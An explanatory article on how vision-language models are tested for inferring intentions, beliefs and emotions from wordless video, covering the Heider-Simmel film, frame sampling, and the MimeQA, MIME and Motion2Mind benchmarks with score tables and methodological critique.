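# Testing whether vision-language models infer intentions, beliefs and emotions from wordless video

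## What these tests ask of a model, and why they remove speech

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Researchers test such models on wordless video, which has no speech, subtitles or narration, to see whether they can infer what the figures on screen want, believe and feel. The figures may be mime artists, people in everyday scenes, infants with their caregivers, or plain triangles moving on a white background. Usually the model receives a clip and a written question. A benchmark is a fixed collection of clips, questions and correct answers, and the correct answers are its answer key.

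### Theory of mind and its parts

These tests concern what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. The term comes from work on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who applied it to attributing states such as wanting, knowing and believing to oneself as well as to others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because they can be used to predict behaviour. According to Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, the ability to explain behaviour separates theory of mind from pattern recognition, as in software that forecasts where a person will walk.

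A silent video might show a woman putting a lunchbox in an office kitchen fridge and leaving. A colleague comes in, takes the lunchbox out, puts a cake in its place, and shuts the lunchbox in a cupboard. When the woman returns, she walks straight to the fridge and opens it, and her shoulders drop.

She wants her lunch, which is a desire. She has decided to get it from the fridge, which is an intention. A desire need not lead to an intention, since she may also want some of the cake without meaning to take any. She believes that the lunchbox is where she left it. A viewer who watched the colleague knows that this is false and has to keep her belief separate from their own. Her dropped shoulders suggest an emotion, probably disappointment. The colleague's intention is harder to infer, because making room for a cake and playing a trick would look the same. The camera recorded none of these states.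 *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about computer vision generally: intentions are not in the pixels, but they govern how the things shown there move.

The kitchen scene copies the best-known test for children. In the Sally and Ann task, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, Ann moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children typically start to give the right answer, the basket, between the ages of three and five. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) found 220 measures in 830 studies. Besides the four states above, its inventory has categories for what a person perceives, what a person knows, and how people understand irony, lies and jokes. Far more of the studies tested beliefs (627) than intentions (36).

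Beaudoin and colleagues also do not count sorting a face or a tone of voice into "sad" or "happy" as theory of mind, nor inferring that people dressed in black at a cemetery are sad. Someone could label the woman at the fridge "disappointed" from her posture alone, without knowing what she had expected to find. Under Quesque and Rossetti's stricter 2020 criteria, which *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarises, a task measures theory of mind only if it requires people to attribute a mental state to someone else and to keep that state distinct from their own. False-belief tasks meet these criteria. According to an analysis that *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* discusses, tasks in which people recognise states from photographs of eyes or from animated shapes do not, because perceptual categorisation may be enough to solve them.

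### The film of 1944

Animated shapes have the longest history in this field. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and laid them on a lit glass plate. A mirror underneath reflected the image into a camera, and they moved the pieces slightly between exposures. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the shapes move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

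In outline, the two triangles meet outside the rectangle and knock against each other while the disc slips inside. The large triangle goes in after the disc. The small one opens the door, the disc gets out, and for a while the large triangle stays shut in. Then it comes out, follows the other two twice around the rectangle until they leave the picture, and strikes the walls until they break. (Even this summary cheats. The two psychologists admitted some "anthropomorphic" words into their own scene list because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.)

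They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" in her last sentence. All the others wrote about living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons and answered ten questions. In this group, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and 27 described the disc as frightened, meek or dependent. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was afraid or wanted protection.

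Agreement was weaker on the reason for the fight. Half of the second group saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's bullying character, and one saw an angry mother whose two children had come home late. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw animate beings, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel gave up counting them. Much of the agreement in the other groups therefore came from the order of the movements, not just from the viewers' readiness to see people in moving cardboard.

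They concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." Viewers see the disc's entry into the house as hiding because a fight is going on outside. They see the same movement by the large triangle a moment later as pursuit because a chase follows. Evidence for a motive can therefore come well before or after the act, so a model has to combine parts of a video to infer the motive. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes later films that conveyed plots other than conflict in 13 to 23 seconds.

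Heider and Simmel wanted to know which movements produced which interpretation, and set aside whether an interpretation was correct. Anyone who turns such a film into a test for models has to judge whether answers are correct, and so needs an answer key.

### How a video reaches a model

*Static or Dynamic* (2025) describes how a model usually processes a film. Software first picks still frames at even intervals. A vision encoder, a neural network that turns images into numbers, cuts the frames into patches and computes features for them. Another layer converts those features into tokens, the units a language model takes as input. The language model then produces its answer from a single sequence containing these visual tokens and the tokens of the instructions and question.

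Processing visual tokens takes a lot of computation, so developers limit their number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with downloadable weights, in which a small network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. One set of tests with these models, described in *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), used two frames per second, up to 768 frames, and at most 196 tokens for each pair of frames. With those settings, a one-minute mime act becomes 120 frames and at most 11,760 visual tokens, and a video reaches the frame limit after six minutes and 24 seconds.

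Other set-ups sample video much less often. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) calculates that a model limited to 64 frames sees about one frame every five seconds of a five-minute video. If a nod takes half a second, the chance that a frame catches it is one in two when frames are one second apart, and one in ten when they are five seconds apart. Even a frame that catches the nod may not be enough, since a head halfway through a nod looks much like a head bent to read. A model like Qwen3-VL receives a timestamp with each pair of frames, so *The Escalator Problem* overstates the loss for such a model when it says that sparse sampling reduces a video to an unordered "bag of frames". Timestamps still cannot recover a gesture that fell between frames.

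By default, Gemini models sample video at one frame per second and load it in a single pass, according to Google's documentation. The documentation also describes a newer "agentic" mode, in which some of the models move around the timeline and adjust frame rate and resolution to suit the question. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* lists several uses for this mode, including finding split-second changes that the default misses. A video benchmark score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and two tests of the same model on the same film may have shown it different frames.

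Sampling more frames does not fix every error. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on brief events. In a sample of 300 videos, 87.7% of the decisive moments lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. Denser sampling helped some models, but many errors remained in a subset where human reviewers judged that the sampled frames contained the answer. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026), going from two frames per second to four raised a base model's score on MotionBench, a test of motion perception, by only 0.99 percentage points. When a model misreads a gesture, then, the final score does not show whether the gesture was missing from the model's input or was there and the model failed to interpret it.

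### What words give away

If the kitchen scene had sound and the woman said, "Who took my lunch? I left it right here," a model with a transcript could report her desire, her belief and her annoyance without seeing any of the video. A correct answer would show only that it understands English. This is a practical worry because many systems rely on transcripts. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 publications on systems that use a language model to interpret human behaviour. The dominant design first compresses video and sound into transcripts or a few key frames and then reasons over those, so much of the gaze and tone of voice is lost before the reasoning starts. Footage without speech leaves the model no transcript to rely on. Mime is an obvious source of such footage, since the performers are already trying to make themselves understood without words.

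Even when a video has no speech, the wording of a question can give away part of the answer. "Why is the woman disappointed when she opens the fridge?" reveals that she is disappointed, and most people could guess the reason without watching the video. The answer options can also give clues. The same review says of Social-IQ, an early benchmark that paired video clips with multiple-choice questions, that models could exploit biases in the data without real social understanding. Heider and Simmel had a version of this problem in 1944. They asked their second group "Why did the two triangles fight?", which reveals that there was a fight. This was acceptable because nearly everyone in the first group had reported a fight without prompting.

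"Without language" can mean that the video contains no words, that the question contains none, or that the answer contains none, and a test may meet only one of these conditions. *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic* describes the Silent Film Task, in which schoolchildren watch short silent clips of deception, misunderstanding and false belief, and answer a question about each clip by explaining a character's behaviour. The question and answer both depend on language. Most benchmarks for vision-language models likewise combine a wordless video with a written question and answer, although a few animation tests have no verbal question.

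Premack and Woodruff had to remove words from both the question and the answer because their subject was a chimpanzee, Sarah. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. Sarah chose a photograph and put it beside the television. She was right 21 times out of 24, and all three errors came from one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box. She could not have succeeded by matching objects, since the same objects appeared in every scene. But the experimenters acknowledged that this first experiment could not show whether Sarah understood what the man wanted or completed a sequence of actions she knew from her own life. Removing words prevents a subject from using language to find the answer, but it does not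 resolve that ambiguity.

### Scores and controls

A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions will score about 25%. Some benchmarks make guessing harder. In Moment-Video, Liu and colleagues ask each four-option question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. A random guesser would manage this once in 256 attempts. Open-ended questions require the model to answer in its own words, so a grader has to decide whether "she is upset that her food is gone" matches "disappointed". The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that compares the free-text answer with the answer key. Moment-Video's judge is instructed not to reinterpret the video, so if the key is wrong, the judge will mark correct answers as errors.

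Testers measure how much the wording of the questions gives away by computing a text-only baseline, which is the model's score when it gets the question but not the video. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, removing the video lowered the trained model's score by 54.45 percentage points on a multiple-choice test about human actions. A drop that large rules out the possibility that the wording alone accounted for the model's score. It does not show which part of the video the model used, and a revealing background might have been as useful as the gesture.

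A human baseline is the score of people who watch the same videos and answer the same questions. It shows whether the questions can be answered, but the comparison with models is uneven because people usually watch the continuous film rather than sampled frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested three people at reduced frame rates on patterns that are visible only in motion. They scored above 95% at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4% at ten and 0% at one. The four models in that comparison, GPT-4o and three early Qwen models, scored zero at every rate, but they are now old, so the human figures are more useful. Few social gestures depend on motion as completely as those patterns do, but a person judging a mime from one frame per second would probably still score below the published human baselines.

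A negative control is a test item in which the thing asked about is absent. It exposes a model that reports that thing every time. Animations of moving shapes are well suited to this. The set in *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* includes four in which two triangles only drift and bounce, though they match the triangles in the other animations as closely as possible in shape and overall speed. A model that also describes a mother coaxing her child in these four is attributing intentions to the triangles regardless of how they move.

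## MimeQA: questions about mime performances at three levels

Mime artists tell a story through gesture and movement, without speech and usually without props, so the audience has to work out which objects are in the scene before it can follow what the characters do with them. *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from such performances. It has 806 questions about 101 videos, and models answer in their own words.

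In ordinary footage, a model can often guess the plot from the objects it detects. For example, someone carrying an umbrella probably expects rain. In a mime performance, the model has to infer the umbrella from a raised fist and hunched shoulders. Li and colleagues cite psychological studies that link understanding pantomime to causal reasoning, working memory and theory of mind. They add that people resort to pantomime when they have a language impairment or share no language with the other person. In *Towards Socially-Intelligent Nonverbal Foundation Models*, on an MIT Media Lab project page, Li names classrooms, therapy and elder care as places where AI will have to understand people "with or without words".

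Unlike a patient who is hiding pain, a mime artist exaggerates and wants to be understood. A model that does well on mime might therefore still miss restrained everyday behaviour. A model might also do badly because it has seen little mime, even if it reads ordinary gestures well.

### From 221 videos to 806 questions

Li and colleagues ran eight YouTube searches, such as "mime skit" and "mime theatre", and downloaded up to 50 results for each. They kept the 221 videos that were one to ten minutes long and had a Creative Commons licence. Two annotators then dropped 120 that had no plot, were too hard to understand, or contained language such as song lyrics or spoken explanations. The remaining 101 videos last 4.57 minutes on average and just under eight hours in total.

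MimeQA excludes videos that were too hard to understand, so every remaining performance made sense to at least one annotator. The human baseline should therefore be higher than it would be on mime videos picked at random from YouTube.

For each remaining video, the annotators wrote questions and one-sentence answers. They aimed for about six questions on single scenes and four on the whole video, plus as many as seemed relevant on what the mime was pretending to hold or do, but they averaged eight questions per video in total. For questions about a single moment or scene, they marked where the relevant segment starts and ends.

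Then a second person, who had not seen the video, watched it and answered the questions. This verifier marked whether each answer agreed with the annotator's and suggested clearer wording for ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues removed the questions with inconsistent answers, which reduced the total from 826 to 806, and reworded about 2.5%.

MimeQA reports "97.58% verifier agreement", which is the share of questions kept after verification (806 of 826). It is therefore weaker evidence than a measure of how often independent raters give the same answer. The verifiers decided for themselves whether their answers matched the key, and the benchmark's creators did all the annotation and verification.

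*MimeQA* gives two incompatible descriptions of where its videos come from. The appendix on limitations describes the cultural contexts as primarily Western, but another appendix reports a check on a random quarter of the videos, in which 56% appeared to be non-Western, many of them from Asia. The check is better evidence than the remark, although it covered only about 25 videos and relied on what the annotators could tell from the footage, title and description. The origin of the videos matters most for questions about manners and morals, where an annotator from one culture may misjudge a performance from another.

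### Seven kinds of question

The questions about one video build on each other. The first is what a person in a black shirt is holding, and the answer in the key is a heavy object, probably a stone. Another is why a person who was reading a book tripped, and the answer is that someone had left a heavy object in the way. A third is what the first person's actions reveal about his personality, and the answer is that he is mischievous because he plays pranks on people walking by. A viewer who didn't recognise the stone would have trouble with all three.

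Li and colleagues sort their questions into three levels by how much of the video the answer draws on. The lowest level has one category, and the other two have three each. Readers can calculate the number of questions in each category from the published percentages.

*Grounding the imagined* (137 questions) asks what object or activity the mime is acting out. In one example, a man on the street mimes playing the violin. In another, a man mimes holding a newspaper or magazine. The annotator instructions describe this level as mainly a "sanity check" on whether the model understands what the mime portrays.

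Scene-level questions cover a short segment of the video. *Temporal reasoning* (98 questions) concerns how events in a scene led to one another, not just their order. One question asks what happened after a person reached out to his friend, and the answer is that he tried to pull the friend onto a train and both fell off. *Affect recognition* (174 questions) covers emotions, including changes of feeling and the mood of a group. One question asks how a man feels towards another who is wearing a hat, and the answer is "annoyed and frustrated". *Intention and behavior* (158 questions) covers the motives behind actions. One question asks why a man gets a woman to look the other way, and the answer is that he wants to steal her food.

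Questions at the global level require information from across the video. *Working memory* questions (77) require the viewer to connect events that are far apart. One asks how the relationship between a mime and some children changed, and the answer is that they were awkward with each other at first and later played happily. *Social judgment* questions (87) cover personality, relationships and whether behaviour fits social norms. One asks how a group shows courage at the end of a video, and the answer is that they keep fighting in a war even though comrades have fallen. *Theory of mind* questions (75) cover beliefs, goals and perspectives. One asks how a group of people would feel at the end of a video, and the answer is disappointed and tired, because they did not win the race.

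That last example could almost be an affect question. It differs from the example of the man annoyed by the man in the hat mainly in requiring the viewer to know how the race went. The category name therefore suggests more than some of its questions require, and none of the examples that Li and colleagues print for it involves a character with a false belief.

The example about courage has a different weakness, because its wording reveals that the group was brave. The wording comes from a template given to the annotators for asking how a person's actions "demonstrate" some social concept. A model that has not seen the video can answer that the group faced danger together and did not give up, and will sometimes be right.

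### Scores of people and models

Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Four are closed models: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The other four have downloadable weights. The researchers told each model that the videos show mime and asked for a one-sentence answer, which GPT-4o then graded. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the overall text-only baseline in the second column.

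| | Overall | Text only | Grounding | Temporal | Affect | Intention | Working memory | Social judgment | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86.0 | – | 89.8 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 15.5 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 43.7 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 34.4 | – | 13.1 | 34.7 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
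| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.6 | 13.3 | 20.4 | 30.6 | 34.5 | 22.8 | 33.7 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 34.5 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 41.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 15.3 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.1 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-Video | 19.4 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 25.9 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 39.1 | 26.7 |

People answered 693 of the 806 questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 309 right. Li and colleagues do not report how many people took the test or how their answers were graded, so small differences between human and model scores mean little. The gap of 48 percentage points is too large for these details to explain.

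The gap between people and models is largest on the grounding questions, which serve as a sanity check. People answered 89.8% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 28.4%, and the open models each answered less than 10%. Most models scored highest on theory of mind or social judgment, the categories that sound hardest. But these global questions also give away more in their wording, so the higher scores don't show that the models understood the characters' minds better than their props.

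Given only the text of the questions, the models scored between 13.2% and 20.6%. These scores are high for questions without answer options, where a random guess is almost never right. The open models' text-only scores were also most of what they scored with the videos. InternVL2.5 scored 20.6% without the videos and 21.6% with them, a difference of about eight questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.8 points higher with the videos, so it did use information from them.

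The closed models' lead over the open models varies by question category. The closed models scored roughly two to four times as high on grounding and temporal questions, but on affect questions the open model VideoLLaMA3 matched Gemini 1.5 Pro and beat GPT-4o.

Differences in frame sampling do not explain this lead. GPT-4o and o3 received at most 64 frames per video, so a question about an eleven-second segment of an average-length video depends on two or three frames. Qwen2.5-VL received two frames per second, more than eight times as many for a video of that length, and still scored 11 points lower than GPT-4o. Comparisons with the two Gemini models are more complicated because those models also received the soundtrack. The annotators excluded videos with lyrics or spoken explanations, but music and sound effects can still convey that a scene is sad or that something has exploded.

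o3 differs from GPT-4o in that it reasons at length before it answers. It had the highest theory-of-mind score of any model, 62.7%, but on grounding it fell behind GPT-4o, with 18 correct answers against 26. Li and colleagues suggest that gains in verbal reasoning may come at the expense of visual perception. That is one possible explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways, and eight questions are a small basis for it.

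### Scores published since then

Nobody appears to have published a MimeQA score for a leading model of 2026. The table therefore covers models that newer ones have replaced, and it is unknown how far the gap between models and people has narrowed.

The later scores that exist come from small models. *Human Behavior Atlas* (Ong, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 datasets into one large benchmark of human behaviour and used MimeQA for the part on nonverbal communication. Four existing models with four to seven billion parameters scored between 2.3% and 9.8% on MimeQA. The highest score came from the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which is a tenth the size of the version in the table above.

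The same team trained three versions of a model called OmniSapiens on the combined data. These versions scored 12.1%, 13.3% and 16.2% on the mime questions. The best one was the 12.1% version with an added module that supplied measurements of faces, body posture and sound, extracted by separate software. The improvement of about four points was the largest relative gain on any of the ten tasks, but the model still got about five out of six questions wrong.

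*OmniSapiens* (Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a successor and changed the training method so that no single task would dominate the learning. The new model had the best average rank across the ten tasks and scored 76.55% on recognising emotions, 12 points more than any earlier model in the comparison. On mime it scored 14.54%, less than the earlier version with the extra module. Two newer general-purpose models in the same comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4-E4B, scored 13.95% and 4.65% on mime. These figures come from a different evaluation set-up, so they cannot be ranked against those in the table. They suggest, however, that training on many kinds of labelled behaviour, most of it with speech, improves performance on mime far less than on emotions.

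### Signs, banners and titles

The videos contain no speech, but some contain writing, such as a sign held up by a performer or a banner announcing the theme. To find these videos, Li and colleagues ran text-recognition software on one frame per second, and a person then discarded meaningless text such as watermarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.8% of the questions correctly on videos with meaningful text and 31.8% on those without. GPT-4o scored 37.9% and 24.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 24.6% and 15.5%. LLaVA-Video was the only model that did no better on videos with text.

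Each model's overall score lies almost exactly halfway between its two partial scores, so about half of the questions belong to videos with meaningful text. For a strictly wordless test, the relevant scores are the lower ones, from videos without such text. On those videos, the best model of 2025 answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

Li and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the models depend on language. The difference fits that explanation, but videos with a banner may also be easier in other ways. For instance, groups that prepare signs may also act out simpler stories. Human scores for the two sets of videos would help to settle this, as would model scores on the same videos with the writing blurred, but Li and colleagues don't report either.

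The test with titles avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL answered the same questions about the same videos, once with the video's title and once without. Adding the title raised its overall score from 20.1% to 24.3%. Its score on working memory questions rose most, from 19.4% to 31.2%, while its score on affect recognition fell slightly. The title may help the model connect distant events by indicating what the story is about, but that would do little to help it identify a facial expression.

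Even when given the title, the model got three-quarters of the questions wrong, and its grounding score rose only from 6.6% to 10.2%, so not knowing the topic was only a small part of its difficulty. Li and colleagues say the improvement exposes a fundamental limitation, which is that models rely heavily on language cues. But theatre audiences also use a programme to help them follow a performance, and nobody tested how much the titles help people.

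### Prompting and training

Asking models to reason step by step, which often helps on mathematical problems, lowered the MimeQA scores of four of the five models tested. GPT-4o's score fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, and VideoLLaMA3's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Only Qwen2.5-VL improved, from 20.1% to 22.2%. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented more details when it reasoned this way, especially on grounding, temporal and affect questions.

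The test may not have measured step-by-step reasoning fairly. Li and colleagues added the instruction to reason step by step to the end of their usual prompt, which already asked for a one-sentence answer. Their general settings also limited every answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. If that limit applied here, a model could have been cut off before it reached a conclusion. o3's strong results on the global questions also suggest that reasoning may help with mime, although reasoning did not help o3 recognise imagined objects.

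Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the large version of Qwen2.5-VL, training it further on 80% of MimeQA and testing it on the rest. Its overall score rose from 22.5% to 26.6%. Its scores rose from 23.5% to 47.1% on working memory and from 44.4% to 55.6% on theory of mind, but fell from 47.4% to 31.6% on social judgment. Its grounding score stayed at 7.1%.

From these results they conclude that fine-tuning improves the model's comprehension of nonverbal behaviour. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 173 questions, on which the number of correct answers rose only from 39 to 46. The doubling in working memory amounts to four more correct answers, the gain in theory of mind to two, and the loss in social judgment to three. With so few questions, the changes in individual categories could easily be chance. The grounding result is also based on few questions (two correct answers out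 of 28, before and after), but it agrees with the low grounding scores in every other test of open models on MimeQA. In a separate experiment, labels from software that recognises actions from body pose raised the grounding score a little and lowered the scores for theory of mind and social judgment.

### Transfer to and from other benchmarks

If a model learns something general from mime, it should also improve on other tests of social understanding. Li and colleagues tested this on two older benchmarks. Social-IQ 2.0 asks about social situations in videos where people talk, and IntentQA asks why people in videos do what they do. Both are multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the options from the questions and used the correct option to grade the model's answers.

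The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on four-fifths of one benchmark, then tested it on the remaining fifth and on the other benchmarks. They repeated this five times so that each fifth served once as the test set. Training on MimeQA raised the score by an average of 3.5 points on MimeQA, 2.6 on IntentQA and 1.2 on Social-IQ 2.0. Training on IntentQA raised the MimeQA score by 1.1 points, and training on Social-IQ 2.0 raised it by 0.4.

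Training on IntentQA raised a model's IntentQA score by 3.7 points, and training on mime raised it almost as much. Training on either of the older benchmarks helped little with mime. Li and colleagues infer that models learn nonverbal skills from mime that carry over to other social tasks, whereas ordinary footage contains less expressive body language and lets models rely on speech.

The gain on IntentQA is reasonably clear, but the gain on Social-IQ 2.0 is not. It is smaller than the reported spread of 3.0 points in either direction, and training on Social-IQ 2.0 itself helped no more than training on MimeQA. Answer style is a simpler possible explanation for part of the effect. All three tests, as used here, reward short answers that match the style of the answer key, and a model could learn that style from mime questions without getting better at reading gestures.

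After training on Social-IQ 2.0, the model improved on MimeQA's theory-of-mind questions (from 21.1% to 27.6%) and intention questions (8.8% to 11.7%), but got worse on temporal questions (9.1% to 7.0%) and working memory (17.0% to 14.2%). Li and colleagues observed that the model improved particularly on questions whose wording supplied enough context, and that the decline often came from the model inventing events. When they asked why a person lost what he was holding, the model trained on mime correctly described a quarrel, while the model trained on Social-IQ 2.0 mistook the quarrel for a dance routine.

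### Four types of error

Li and colleagues sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers on 20 videos by cause. They attributed 40.2% to imagined objects, 23.8% to a poor grasp of subtle social signals, 15.6% to language bias and 13.9% to invented stories. The remaining 6.6% fitted none of these. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one might fail in different proportions.

A scene with a firecracker shows the most common type of mistake. A girl throws the firecracker on the ground, and a boy walks in without noticing, gets hurt and falls. Asked what caused the boy to lie on the ground, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that a flower pot had fallen on his head. It took from the question that the boy was lying down and supplied a plausible but wrong cause. Such mistakes carry over to later questions. In another video, the model answered that a man had grabbed a trapeze, when he was lifting two children onto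 his shoulders. It correctly described what happened next, that the man juggled the children, only when the question mentioned the children.

In the example of a missed social signal, a man picks up a book but keeps turning to video games. Asked whether he enjoys reading, the model said yes and pointed out that he laughs and then cries at a sad scene. According to the answer key, he probably does not enjoy it, because he goes back to his games every time. Li and colleagues criticize the model for judging by the man's first reactions and ignoring what he does afterwards. That criticism is fair, but the question is a poor test because a person can enjoy a book and still find a game harder to resist, a possibility left open by the word "probably" in the key.

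Li and colleagues illustrate language bias with a sketch in which surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. The question is "How do the surgeons' actions align with their professionalism?" Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer was that the surgeons showed professionalism by operating, carrying a stretcher and mourning the patient's death. Li and colleagues say that the model answered "blindly", from assumptions acquired in training on text. This is only partly right, since the question mentions neither a stretcher nor a death and the model probably took both from the video. It seems to have followed some of the plot and then fitted what it saw to the question's suggestion that the surgeons were professional. It also missed the phones, which are the point of the joke. A neutral question, such as how well the surgeons did their job, would help show how much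 of the error came from the wording.

The example of the model inventing a story comes from a performance in which a woman hopes for a life with a loving family and then loses her family to gunfire. Asked how her hope differs from reality, the model answered that she wanted to conduct an orchestra but ended up playing the violin and the piano. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any words that could have told the model what the performance was about. The model could equally have mistaken the woman's arm movements for conducting and based the rest of its story on that. If so, this is the same kind of error as the flower pot, and the share of errors that begin with a misread imagined object or activity would be higher than 40.2%.

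## Mimed actions and body language: MIME and Motion2Mind

The performances in MimeQA combine imagined objects with a plot, other performers and sometimes a written sign, so a wrong answer can have many causes. Two other benchmarks from 2025 concentrate on movement. MIME (Mime Identification Multimodal Evaluation) shows an animated figure acting out a single activity, such as a basketball shot, and the model has to name it. Motion2Mind uses clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows in which someone makes a movement such as touching their neck or leaning forward. The model has to notice the movement and work out what, if anything, it reveals about the person's state of mind.

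### Ten versions of each mime

Cho, Lin and colleagues, in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), started with 75 activities that people can act out without the usual object or surroundings, such as playing the violin without a violin or swimming on dry land. They left out waving and the thumbs-up because those gestures don't normally need an object or particular surroundings. Two actors, one of them a professional, performed each activity three times in motion-capture suits, whose markers let cameras record the position of the body and fingers. Three of the researchers then labelled the animations without seeing the name of the action. They kept an animation only if at least two of them gave it the same label, which left 86 recordings of 47 activities.

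A motion-capture recording contains the movement but not the person or the place, so graphics software can apply it to any character in front of any picture. All ten versions use the same movement. The standard one shows a man in casual clothes against a blank background. In the other nine, Cho and colleagues replaced him with a woman, turned the camera by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, put the figure in a science-fiction spacesuit, or added a photograph behind either the man or the spacesuited figure. The photograph either fits the action (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or is misleading (a living room).

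Models answer the question about each video in two formats. In multiple choice, the model picks one of four actions. Cho and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from MIME's other actions, after removing the ten closest in meaning to the right one. In the open format, the model answers in fewer than five words, and software measures how close in meaning this is to the answer key. This method needs no LLM judge, but it makes mistakes, such as giving credit for a baseball swing when the mime shows a pitch, or none for "pulling" when the key has "dragging".

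Sixty people from an engineering school at the University of Southern California answered the same questions, three for each video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and three of the six models, with multiple choice first and the open format second.

| Version | Humans | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 / 89.5 | 52.3 / 19.8 | 41.9 / 11.6 | 39.5 / 5.8 |
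| Fitting background | 98.5 / 89.2 | 68.6 / 51.2 | 66.3 / 39.5 | 68.6 / 38.4 |
| Misleading background | 99.2 / 93.4 | 37.2 / 12.8 | 37.2 / 3.5 | 32.6 / 1.2 |
| Spacesuit | 98.5 / 93.8 | 44.2 / 8.1 | 33.7 / 8.1 | 34.9 / 0.0 |
| Spacesuit, fitting background | 99.2 / 94.1 | 75.6 / 46.5 | 67.4 / 33.7 | 64.0 / 30.2 |
| Spacesuit, misleading background | 99.2 / 95.0 | 36.1 / 3.5 | 36.1 / 2.3 | 30.2 / 0.0 |
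| Woman | 98.5 / 90.3 | 47.7 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 12.8 | 41.9 / 9.3 |
| Camera at 90° | 98.8 / 95.0 | 47.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 15.1 | 39.5 / 7.0 |
| Camera at 180° | 98.8 / 90.7 | 52.3 / 17.4 | 43.0 / 13.9 | 50.0 / 3.5 |
| Camera at 270° | 98.7 / 85.1 | 53.5 / 23.3 | 47.7 / 13.9 | 43.0 / 8.1 |

The other three models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, scored between 29.1% and 34.9% on the standard version in multiple choice and 2.3% in the open format. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were small or inexpensive even then, so the table is weak evidence about the best models of that time and weaker still about those of 2026.

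Cho and colleagues conclude from the rotated versions that models handle a change of viewpoint less well than people do. The evidence is weak, because the pattern appears only in multiple choice, where people are so close to 100% that their scores can hardly vary. In the open format, people's scores varied more across the four angles than any model's did. One answer is worth 1.2 percentage points, so most of the differences between camera angles, or between the man and the woman, could be due to chance.

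### Fitting and misleading backgrounds

The photographs made a much larger difference. With a fitting photograph behind the man, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 17 correct open answers out of 86 to 44, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B went from five to 33. With a misleading photograph, Gemini got 11 right and Qwen got one. The other models also did better with fitting photographs. Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, did slightly better even with a misleading photograph than with none.

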